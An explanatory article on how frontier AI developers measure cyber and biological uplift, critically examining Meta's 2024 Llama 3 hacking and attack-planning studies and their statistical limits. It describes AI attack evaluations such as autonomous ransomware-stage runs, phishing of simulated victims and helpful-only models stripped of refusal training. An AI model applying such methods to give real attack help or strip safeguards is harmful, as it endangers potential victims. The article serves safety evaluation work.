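# Human uplift trials and benchmark testing in cyber and biological assessments of frontier AI models

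## What a human uplift trial measures and what a benchmark measures

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are built on large language models, which answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks on request. These abilities could also help someone who wants to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Before releasing a new model, developers such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon therefore test how much it would add to what such a person can already do with a search engine, textbooks and ordinary software.

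Cyber and biological assessments of frontier AI models rely on two main kinds of evidence. In a human uplift trial, people do a task with and without the model, and researchers measure the difference in what they achieve, which is called uplift. Meta ran such trials in 2024 to test whether its Llama 3 models helped people with hacking and with planning chemical and biological attacks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score the model without a human user. Both methods help estimate how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it.

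A developer reports its safety tests in a system card published with the model. It may also have committed in advance to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will add safeguards or hold back release. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its release cannot be undone and a wrong test result can do more harm. A closed developer keeps the parameters private and offers the model only through its own services. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a closed developer can still tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release.

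### From a score to harm

Several steps, any of which can fail, separate a model's high score on questions about a field from an attack. A person has to ask the model for help and get advice they can use. They then have to use that advice to finish a task they would otherwise have failed, and the finished task has to lead to harm.

A benchmark produces only a score. Whether a good score turns into help depends on the user, who may not know what to ask or be able to tell a sound answer from a mistaken one. The gap between a model's score and the help it gives can be wide. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But when 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that summer, access to AI models made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks.

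A trial measures the finished task, or at least a finished plan. It measures the model's advice and people's use of it together, so a poor result may come from a weak model or from unpractised users. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One expected a complete newcomer to AI to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial held at release can therefore understate how much the model will help people later.

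Neither method measures whether a finished task would lead to harm. Researchers ask participants either to write a plan, which specialists then grade, or to carry out a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists estimated each plan's chance of success, but nobody carried one out, and the researchers acknowledge that such estimates are projections. Harmless substitutes may be easier or harder than the dangerous task.

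The choice of tasks and participants further limits what a trial can show. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes the study did not test. Researchers also cannot recruit actual attackers, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample "probably impossible".

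### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

The simplest measure of uplift is the result with the model minus the result without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend a ratio instead, the result with the model divided by the result without it. A ratio of 1 means no change and a ratio of 2 means the result doubled. They argue that a ratio is easy to understand and lets readers compare studies that measure different things, such as accuracy and speed.

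The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions of the same result. If the share of people who succeed rises from 1% to 5%, the difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 5. A rise from 40% to 44% has the same difference, but a ratio of only 1.1. For a rare and catastrophic act, the first change looks far more alarming, and only the ratio reflects that. But the ratio is hard to interpret at the extremes. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has made a new act possible. In a small trial, the absence of unaided successes may be luck, since zero successes among 50 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. When many people succeed unaided, the ratio has a low ceiling. If 20% do, it cannot exceed 5 even if everyone with the model succeeds. Reporting the difference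 and the ratio together with the raw counts is safest.

Despite its name, uplift can be negative. A model may mislead people or waste their time.

### The control condition

The control condition measures how people perform without the model. It can be a separate group of participants or a stage of the study, usually with ordinary internet access. Without that access, the measured uplift would include everything a search engine already provides. But search engines now include AI answers, and control participants can open a public chatbot on their own phones. If they do, the gap between the groups shrinks and the model looks safer than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, suggests monitored devices and limits on which sites the control group may visit.

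The control condition also sets the baseline for uplift. A trial whose control group uses plain web search estimates what the model adds to a world without AI help. If the control group uses last year's model instead, the trial estimates only the latest improvement, and a series of small improvements can add up to a large change that no single trial shows. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

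In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled might choose the model, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for uplift. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, which statistical analysis can account for. Participants still know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how hard they work. Graders, however, can score the results without knowing which group produced them.

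In a before-and-after design, the same people work first without the model and then with it. Each person's results are compared with their own earlier results, so the study needs fewer participants. But people also improve with practice, or tire, between the two stages. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier measurement of the same people is no substitute for a randomized control group.

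Gupta and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. Some participants planned without the model, others planned with it from the start, and a third group planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that writing a plan and improving one are different abilities, and that a study should test both. But the extra day may also explain the difference. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so the change between the two days includes the effects of both the model and another day's work.

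### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

The number of participants matters a great deal. In an invented example, 50 people attempt a task with internet access only, and 10 succeed. Another 50 also have the model, and 15 succeed. The success rate rises from 20% to 30%, a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5.

The counts would have been different with different volunteers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the data are consistent with the AI model slightly hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

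| People in each group | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 15 | 10 points | about −7 to +27 points |
| 500 | 100 | 150 | 10 points | about +5 to +15 points |

With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval excludes zero. The model is equally helpful in both rows.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with 50 people in each group has about a 21% chance of detecting the effect. With 500 in each group, the chance is about 96%. Real trials tend to be closer to the smaller size. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, on subjects from biology to software engineering, had a median of 110 participants.

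A null result, in which researchers find no statistically significant difference, does not show that there is no difference. If the small trial had found 10 successes in each group, the interval would still have run from about −16 to +16 points. A developer who cited that trial as proof of safety would be ignoring a possible rise from 20% to 36%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, in which researchers state beforehand how large an uplift would worry them and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size.

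Specialists disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm and ask for at least 95% power at the 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could mislead a young field. In the example, that would cut the small trial's power from about 21% to about 5%. Gupta and colleagues also set a demanding rule, counting uplift as material only if a measure rose by at least a tenth of its range and passed a corrected significance test in both of their comparisons. Such rules suit a researcher who wants to be sure that an effect exists. They are wrong for a release decision because they require proof of uplift, so a model will pass if its trial is too small to detect any.

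### Scoring the model itself

Tests of the model alone don't require recruiting people, and question benchmarks are the cheapest of these tests. The model answers a fixed list of questions, often multiple choice, and a program usually marks the answers, so testers can repeat the test on every new version. A high score may reflect answers that were in the model's training data. A benchmark can also become saturated, which means that models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Low scores used to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than a specialist was assumed to be unable to replace one. METR notes that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. These high scores remove that reassurance, but they don't show that a novice could put the knowledge to use.

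In an automated agent task, the model uses software tools to work through many steps towards a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and a program checks whether it succeeded. This tests whether the model can complete a task without a person. The result is more informative for cyberattacks, which take place on computers, than for biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

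In an expert-graded task, the model or a person using it produces a long piece of work, such as a plan, and specialists mark it against a rubric. This captures qualities that a multiple-choice test cannot, but grading is slow and graders disagree. Gupta and colleagues had at least four specialists mark each plan and brought in another when the scores differed too much. Developers also use expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help and rate what they find. Red teaming can show that a model gives such help, but without a control condition it cannot show how much the model adds to what a search engine offers.

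A score of 60% means little until the reader knows how people do on the same test. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that such human baselines are vital for interpreting results and that current ones need more rigor. The word "expert" can cover very different levels of knowledge, and a handful of volunteers gives only a rough average. A human baseline compares a person's performance with the model's, while a control condition lets a trial compare people who have the model with people who do not. The two are easy to confuse. Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to test the model alone on the same task as well, to show whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on its output.

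Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which complicates all these tests. A refusal counts as a failure on a benchmark even if the model could have answered correctly, and a determined user may get around it. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates tests of a model's maximum ability, made before safeguards are in place, from tests of the safeguards. Participants in a trial may receive either the helpful-only model or the one trained to refuse. For a closed model, a helpful-only test estimates what could happen if the safeguards failed. For an open-weight model, it is closer to a test of ordinary use, because users can retrain a downloaded copy to stop refusing.

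Benchmark scores might one day replace some trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression, a formula fitted to past trials that predicts a new model's uplift from its scores on several benchmarks. Developers would then run a full trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a set limit. Fitting the formula would require many trials of different models on comparable tasks, and few such trials exist.

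## Meta's 2024 hacking study with Llama 3

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 language models, with open weights. Two papers from Meta report tests of whether the model would help people break into computers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the whole model family and gives one paragraph to the study with human participants. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the same study at length, along with a set of automated tests.

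In the human study, 62 Meta employees tried to break into practice computers, first with a search engine alone and then with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. They did not do significantly better with the model.

### Participants and tasks

Meta advertised the study in employee interest groups, and 141 people volunteered. Of these, 97 met the conditions, which included full-time employment and familiarity with the Linux command line. Meta scheduled 85 of them for a session, and 62 finished both hours.

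Volunteers reported their own experience of offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to find their weaknesses. Wan and colleagues classed 31 of them as experts based on professional experience, hacking competitions and certificates. The other 31 counted as novices whatever their job, but they were technical staff already familiar with the Linux terminal, so the results do not cover people without computing skills.

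Each participant attacked two practice machines on Hack The Box, a service that simulates hacking targets. The researchers divided an attack into four phases: finding the machine and the services it runs, identifying a likely weakness, using that weakness to get in, and gaining full control. They recorded how many phases each person completed and how long each phase took.

For the first hour, participants could search the web but not use any language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent a second hour on a different machine of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3 405B in a chat window. They did not know which model it was, and nobody told them how much to use it. The model had no connection to the hacking tools, so participants copied text between the chat and their own command line. Half of each group, chosen at random, attacked the two machines in reverse order,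 so a difference in their difficulty would not distort the comparison.

Participants timed themselves and noted when they finished a phase. The study lead then read the log of their commands, corrected the times, and removed any phase that did not meet the criteria.

Shortly after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that Meta seemed to have tested only the version with safety training, which users can cheaply remove. It called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". Wan and colleagues answer much of the complaint for the hacking study in their appendix, where they say participants used an "unmoderated" model. They do not explain the word. It could mean a helpful-only model, which they say they used in their phishing test, or the ordinary model without an additional filter.

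### Results for novices and experts

The novices completed 32 phases in the hour without the model and 39 in the hour with it, a rise of 22%. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Both groups were faster with it on phases they reached in both hours, novices by an average of 9 minutes 12 seconds per phase and experts by 1 minute 44 seconds. No novice completed all four phases in either hour.

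| | 31 novices | 31 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with the model | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| p-value for phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| Said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model | 22 people | 17 people |
| Said it helped them "quite a bit" or "a lot" | 16 people | 12 people |
| Said it reduced their mental effort | 22 people | 13 people |

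Neither group's change in completion was statistically significant. The novices' p-value was 0.34, meaning that if only luck separated the two hours, a gap at least as large as theirs would appear about one time in three.

The raw numbers are small. The 31 novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, and they completed about a quarter of these unaided and just under a third with the model, an average of 1.03 and 1.26 phases per person. The time savings are based on even less data, because they come only from people who reached the same phase in both hours. Wan and colleagues write that these phases would not have taken novices much longer without the model, but the nine minutes saved are a sizeable part of an hour.

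Many of the novices felt that the model had helped, but after a correction for the number of survey questions, the only statistically significant favorable result was that novices reported less mental effort. People's opinions of the model were also only weakly correlated with how much faster they worked, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.19. Asking users whether a model helped them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they achieve.

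The experts were less impressed. One said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". Another found that it wasted time by offering more help than the task required, and a third joked that it was "as bad as I am" at breaking into the machines. The comments suggest that the results differed because general advice about what to try next helps novices, while experts already know it and need the specific method, which the model often got wrong. The study was too small to confirm this.

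### The effect of the fixed order

Every participant hacked for an hour without the model and then for an hour with it. Meta randomized the order of the machines but not the order of these two stages, so the measured effect of the model includes any other difference between a participant's first and second hour.

Some of these differences would make the model look more helpful than it was. Participants could reuse methods from the first hour and were still warmed up after such a short break. Others would make it look less helpful. Some early sessions overran, so people with meetings to attend may have rushed the end. One participant lost time by letting the model finish its long answers, believing that the observers wanted the complete output. Wan and colleagues print an example in which the model took 37 seconds to write one answer.

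If practice alone would have raised the novices' total from 32 phases to 37, the model accounts for only two of the seven extra phases. If tiredness and haste would instead have cut the total to 27, the model accounts for a gain of 12. The study cannot distinguish between these cases because nobody spent the second hour working without the model.

A separate control group would have solved this problem. Meta had separate control teams in its chemical and biological study of the same year. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomized trials with at least two groups. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a later hacking trial by the research institute RAND that also compared people who had AI tools with separate control groups. Meta could also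 have given half the participants the model in the first hour, although they might then have used what they learned from it in the second hour.

To use separate groups, Meta would have had to split its 31 novices into groups of 15 and 16, and Wan and colleagues say that a shortage of proctors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts had already kept the study smaller than they wanted. But Meta's analysis seems to have given up the main advantage of comparing people with themselves. The researchers used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups finish something and can include people who never finish. In its standard form, the test treats the two sets of results as if they came from different people.

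### Volunteers, easy machines and one hour

Meta's employees may not resemble the novices or experts who would carry out real attacks. The participants also volunteered, and 23 of the 85 whom Meta scheduled did not complete the study. The split between novices and experts relied on self-reports. A model outage interrupted one session, so seven of the 31 experts did their second hour on a later day.

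Both machines were easy. Most Hack The Box users had rated them in the lowest three of its ten difficulty levels. A model might help less on a harder target because its advice would be wrong more often, or more because people would get stuck more often without it. One hour is also short for an attack. A person with several days could learn how to prompt the model and recover from its mistakes, but would also have more time to find the answer by searching the web.

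One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about another cybersecurity study, and asked "who cares about the uplift" if its practice environments did not resemble real networks. Meta's study is still informative because real attacks involve similar phases, but a result from two easy machines is weak evidence about an attack on a defended company network.

### Whether a 22% gain supports "no uplift"

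Wan and colleagues describe the result in several ways, some better supported than others. They write that the model gave no statistically significant uplift, which is accurate. They also call the uplift for both groups "negligible", which is a much stronger claim. In the appendix, they write more cautiously that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the gain came from the model, chance or bias in the design. They add in a table of limitations that "only large effect sizes can be detected".

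They do not say how large, but the published counts allow a rough estimate. The novices completed 1.22 times as many phases in the hour with the model as in the hour without it. Treating each completed phase as an independent event gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 1.95 for that ratio. The data are therefore consistent with the model cutting the novices' progress by about a quarter or nearly doubling it.

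Under the same simplification, a log-rank test on the study's 71 completed phases has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model roughly doubles the rate at which people complete phases. If the true increase was 22%, the chance of detecting it was about 13%. An 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size would have required around 800 completed phases, or some 350 novices working at the same pace. These calculations leave out the effects of the fixed order, which a larger sample would not remove.

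The result is therefore better evidence against a dramatic effect on novices than it is for "no uplift". If Llama 3 405B had let most technical staff take over an easy machine within an hour, the study would almost certainly have shown it, but none of the 31 novices managed this. The small sample still leaves some doubt, since zero successes among 31 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The evidence about experts is no stronger, because a 6% drop with a p-value of 0.75 is easily compatible with a modest benefit.

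Following more recent guidance would have made the study's limits clearer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting an effect's size and confidence interval instead of just stating whether it is significant. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that reports on uplift studies state what the experiment had the power to detect. Meta partly did this by acknowledging that it could detect only large effects. It also published the novices' raw counts, its p-values and a long list of the study's weaknesses, which outsiders needed to judge its claim.

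In *Llama Llama 3 405B*, a commentary on the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Meta's safety testing would have caught a problem, but assumed there was none to catch because models were not yet that dangerous. Meta's automated tests provided some independent support for that view.

### The automated tests

Alongside the human study, Wan and colleagues ran automated tests of three abilities that an attacker could use: hacking without human help, exploiting flaws in small programs, and phishing. Other tests covered weaknesses in applications built on language models, such as insecure code. Meta released the automated tests publicly, so other researchers can run them on new models.

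For the autonomous attack test, the researchers gave a model control of a Linux computer and had it attack a Windows server. In each of 100 rounds, the model wrote a command, the computer ran it, and the model used the output to write the next command. The goals followed the stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Language models then judged which goals each run had met.

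In a passage about Llama 3, the main text of *CYBERSECEVAL 3* gives a total of 85 test runs, but only 43 of them used Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts only those 43, with 20 for the 70B version of the model and 23 for the 405B version. A table in the appendix to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* shows that the other runs were 22 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 20 with Qwen2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model.

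The Llama models were good at finding the services on the target machine but poor at using what they found. According to both papers, every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The 70B model still met more than half of the simplest goals, and the 405B model met several of medium difficulty, including moving data around the network. None of the four models met a high-risk goal. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low, but they used a simple setup and acknowledge that a skilled user who retrained the model or built better software around it might achieve more.

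Each exploitation challenge was a small program with a deliberate flaw, and the model had to produce an input that would trigger it. Llama 3 405B did best of the models tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress, not a breakthrough. The setup probably lowered the models' scores here too. Naptime, a system built by Google researchers that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in several steps, had raised scores on an earlier version of Meta's tests by up to 20 times. Anyone can add a system like this to an open-weight model after release, so a score from a single plain prompt is a low estimate of what the model can do.

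In the phishing test, each model chatted with a simulated victim, played by another language model, and tried to persuade it to do something unsafe, such as install harmful software. A judge model scored 250 conversations per model. Four people also rated ten conversations per model on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced them. Their average ratings were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo and 2.62 for Llama 3 405B, both close to "intermediate", and their ratings agreed closely with the judge model's.

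*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports success rates of 24% for Llama 3 70B and 14% for the larger 405B. These rates are weak evidence of how well the models would deceive real people, because Llama 3 70B both played the victim and judged the outcome. When Meta tested that model, it was trying to deceive a copy of itself and was graded by another. The human ratings are a useful check on how persuasive the conversations were, but they cannot show whether a real employee would have been deceived.

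### What the human study added

A model that fails to carry out an attack on its own may still help a person, who can discard its bad suggestions and act on the good ones. Meta needed human participants to test for that. If the novices had done much better with the model, its failed autonomous runs would have been falsely reassuring.

The volunteers' first hour in the human study also allowed a comparison with ordinary web search. In the automated tests, Meta mostly compared Llama 3 with other language models. Wan and colleagues concluded from the phishing test, for example, that the Llama models were unlikely to be a greater risk than the alternatives already available, which would be true even if every model were dangerous.

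Including experts was also valuable. A model could help novices become attackers or make skilled attackers more effective, and a trial with novices alone would miss the second danger. The two groups' results moved in opposite directions, which an average across all 62 people would have hidden. The comments also gave Meta some idea of why the experts gained so little, which no benchmark score could have done.

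Meta's human study and its autonomous runs both suggested that the model had limited ability, but the two kinds of test can give different results. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired those with similar experience of penetration testing, the authorized hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. They randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent, which can run commands itself, and prohibited the other from using any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, and the average score was 65.95 with the agent and 26.75 without it.

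Yu and colleagues also ran the same model on the same network without a person. It scored 76, above the average for either group, but never got into the internal part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found weaknesses there, compared with three of the 20 without it. The model had only one run alone, so its failure may have been due to chance. Still, an assessment based on that run would not have shown how far people could get with the model's help.

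Yu and colleagues' trial had fewer participants than Meta's but found a clear difference. The effect was much larger, each person had eight hours instead of one, and the trial compared people working under the same conditions. Comparing the two studies does not show how much models improved between 2024 and 2026, because the tasks, participants and software all differed. Meta's volunteers had to copy every suggestion from a chat window into their own terminal, while participants in the later trial could hand over whole stretches of the work.

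Meta's result is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about risk. RAND's researchers still found mostly insignificant uplift with models from 2025. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI available by April 2026 had made offensive hacking much more accessible to people without special expertise.

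## Meta's 2024 chemical and biological planning study, and its reporting after Llama 3

Meta ran a second human trial in 2024 to test whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. Unlike the hacking study, it had separate control teams. Meta reported that the model gave no significant uplift, but it described the trial in only five paragraphs of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and published none of the numbers behind that result.

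### Six hours to write a plan

Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Meta recruited people for their scientific or operational background and paired them by skill. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience. Each plan had to cover four stages: obtaining the agent, producing it, making it into a weapon and delivering it. Teams also had to deal with practical obstacles in the scenarios, such as restricted materials and the risk of discovery.

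Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read PDFs, run code and look things up in hundreds of relevant scientific papers Meta had preloaded. This setup was much closer to what a determined user might build than the plain chat window in the hacking study. Any improvement might have come partly from the preloaded papers. Meta found no significant improvement even with this extra help, which is a little more reassuring than the same result from a bare chatbot.

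Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every stage of each plan on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. Meta then used a Delphi process, in which graders compare their reasons and score again to bring their scores closer together. It combined the results into one overall score per plan.

Before the main study, Meta ran a preliminary one to check the design. The preliminary study included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a trial needs to detect an effect of a chosen size.

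Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than control teams. Meta reports the same result for each model size (70B and 405B) and each type of scenario (chemical and biological). After checking the results with specialists, it judged that releasing the models was unlikely to increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

### Numbers missing from the paper

Meta does not report the number of teams, either group's scores, the difference between them, a confidence interval, or the smallest effect the trial could have detected. It also does not say whether teams were randomly assigned to use the model, whether the graders knew which plans came from teams that had the model, or whether the model still had its refusal training.

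Meta says its power analysis ensured that the sample was "sufficient for statistical analysis", but that means little without the effect size it wanted to detect.

The plans' scores matter as much as the difference between the groups, because "no significant uplift" could describe two different results. If no plan was workable, the model did not make anyone dangerous. If the control teams already wrote workable plans, the model had little room to improve them, and the finding would be alarming because teams could plan an attack without the model's help.

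The subgroup results are weaker evidence than the overall result because each uses only some of the teams. Halving the number of teams makes the smallest detectable effect about 1.4 times as large. Meta does not mention separate results for low-skill and moderate-skill teams, although it recruited people by skill.

### RAND's exercise of 2023

The closest public precedent is a red-team exercise that RAND ran in the summer of 2023 with two unnamed language models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two, chosen at random, also had one model each.

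Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological or operational feasibility. They scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, those who had given the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, the others added their views, and everyone scored again. Because an attack needs both parts to work, the researchers combined the two ratings by multiplying them and taking the square root, which lowers the score of a plan that is weak on one scale. A plan rated 5 and 1 gets 2.2, compared with 3 for a plan rated 3 on both scales.

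| | Meta's study | RAND's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | 2 people | 3 people |
| Working time | 6 hours | up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks |
| Help for teams with a model | internet and Llama 3 with search, document and code tools | internet and one of two models in a chat window |
| Number of teams | no figure in the paper | 4 without a model, 8 with one |
| Average score without a model | no figure in the paper | 3.52 out of 9 |
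| Average score with a model | no figure in the paper | 3.30 out of 9 |
| Result | no significant uplift | 0.22 points lower with a model, p = 0.64 |

Mouton and colleagues published the score of every plan, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data are consistent with a model making plans either worse or better.

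The researchers say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would have taken ten times as many teams. The first figure is optimistic because, judging by the published scores, a true effect of 1 point would have been statistically significant only about half the time. The effect would have had to be about 1.4 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

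With so few teams, a single team can change the result. One of the four control teams used the first page of its plan to dispute its scenario's premise and got the lowest score of the four. Excluding that scenario increases the model-assisted teams' deficit from 0.22 to about 0.57 points.

Three extra teams, all with a model and working on the same scenario, scored very differently depending on who was in them. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were highly experienced with language models, scored 5.24, the best result in the exercise. However, only four specialists rated that plan, and they did so without the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, the team also seemed to owe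 its success to careful reading of academic papers and not to the model. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. A Delphi process can reduce disagreement among graders, but reducing the effect of differences between teams requires more teams or more closely matched ones.

RAND's combined score also masked opposite differences in its components. Teams with one of the models averaged 0.88 points higher than control teams on operations and 0.50 points lower on biology. Neither difference was significant, and they nearly canceled out in the combined score. Meta pooled four stages into one score and did not publish results for the individual stages, so outsiders cannot tell whether its score masked similar differences.

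RAND tested only models with their safeguards in place, and one model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. A null result under those conditions is weak evidence about an open-weight model, because users can train it to stop refusing. If Meta's teams had the ordinary version of Llama 3, Meta's study has the same weakness.

RAND's strongest evidence is that no plan, whether written with or without a model, reached the range the researchers call satisfactory. This supports their conclusion that attack planning was "beyond the existing capability frontier of LLMs" better than the null result does, because it does not depend on detecting a difference between groups. They also acknowledge that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

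### How large Meta's trial would have had to be

Meta improved on RAND's design by giving its teams better tools and running a preliminary study. Its shorter exercise also made a larger trial feasible. Two people working for six hours spend 12 person-hours on a plan, while a RAND team could spend up to 240, so Meta could have run 20 teams with the person-hours available to one RAND team.

The short deadline could have affected the result in either direction. One RAND team said its model "just saves time", and such a model should help most when time is short. But six hours is little time to learn how to use a model well, and real attackers would have weeks or months.

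The variation in RAND's scores gives a rough idea of how many teams Meta would have needed. RAND's scores typically differed from their group's average by about 0.9 points. If Meta's scores had varied as much on the same scale, the smallest effect its trial had an 80% chance of detecting would have depended on the number of teams as follows.

| Teams with the model and teams without it | People in the trial | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
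|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 40 | about 1.2 points |
| 25 and 25 | 100 | about 0.7 points |
| 100 and 100 | 400 | about 0.35 points |

Meta would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing a full-point improvement in the smallest of these trials, but would almost certainly have found one in the largest. Readers can't tell from Meta's paper which of these is closer to the trial it ran.

Meta had good reason to keep its scenarios and the finished plans secret, but the number of teams and their average scores would not help an attacker. RAND published such figures six months before Meta released Llama 3.1, and Meta published counts and p-values for its hacking study. Under STREAM, the proposed reporting standard, developers would report the same kind of detail.

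### What the result can support for open weights

The study gives some support to the narrow claim that, in 2024, six hours with Llama 3 and a good set of tools did not make small teams of limited skill dramatically better at planning an attack. Accepting even this claim requires trusting Meta that the trial was large enough to detect a dramatic improvement. The study did not include highly trained people or test whether anyone could carry out a plan.

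Meta could not withdraw Llama 3 after releasing the weights, so its evidence had to remain valid for as long as people used the model. During that time, users could retrain it on specialist material, connect it to newer software, combine it with other models or get better at using it.

A null result covers such changes only if it leaves a wide margin, which the upper end of the confidence interval would have shown. An interval that ruled out all but a trivial improvement would have left room for better tools. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that in their own study they did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and they call the durability of their finding an open question.

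Meta's current policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adopted in April 2026, requires testers who assess a model for open release to consider attackers who can change its behavior through further training. The testers must also train the model on the dangerous subject themselves to estimate the most it could do. Meta mentions no such training in its five paragraphs on the 2024 Llama 3 study.

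Llama 3 probably adds little to the risk now, because anyone looking for help can download a better model. But Meta could not count on that when it released the weights, and every developer could use the same argument to justify almost any release.

### Uplift in Meta's 2025 framework and the Llama 4 model card

In February 2025 Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, a policy on when it would restrict or stop work on a dangerous model. Version 1.1 bases two of its three risk levels, high and moderate, on how much uplift a model gives towards an attack. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* explained that a high-risk model would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic attack but would not make the attack possible by itself. A critical-risk model would enable an attack that could not happen without it.

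Uplift was thus central to the policy, but human trials were optional. According to the framework, evaluations "can involve" uplift studies, along with automated tests and red teaming. Meta could therefore decide how much uplift a model gave without measuring what anyone achieved with it, relying instead on experts' judgment of what a benchmark score or a red-teaming session meant for a real attacker.

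Two months later Meta released its Llama 4 models, again with open weights. The model card published with *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* names three critical risk areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, child safety, and help with cyberattacks. It describes recurring red teaming and work with specialists in these areas, but gives no scores for chemical or biological risk and no results from a human trial. If Meta ran a trial, it did not publish the design or the outcome, whereas for Llama 3 it had at least described what the participants did.

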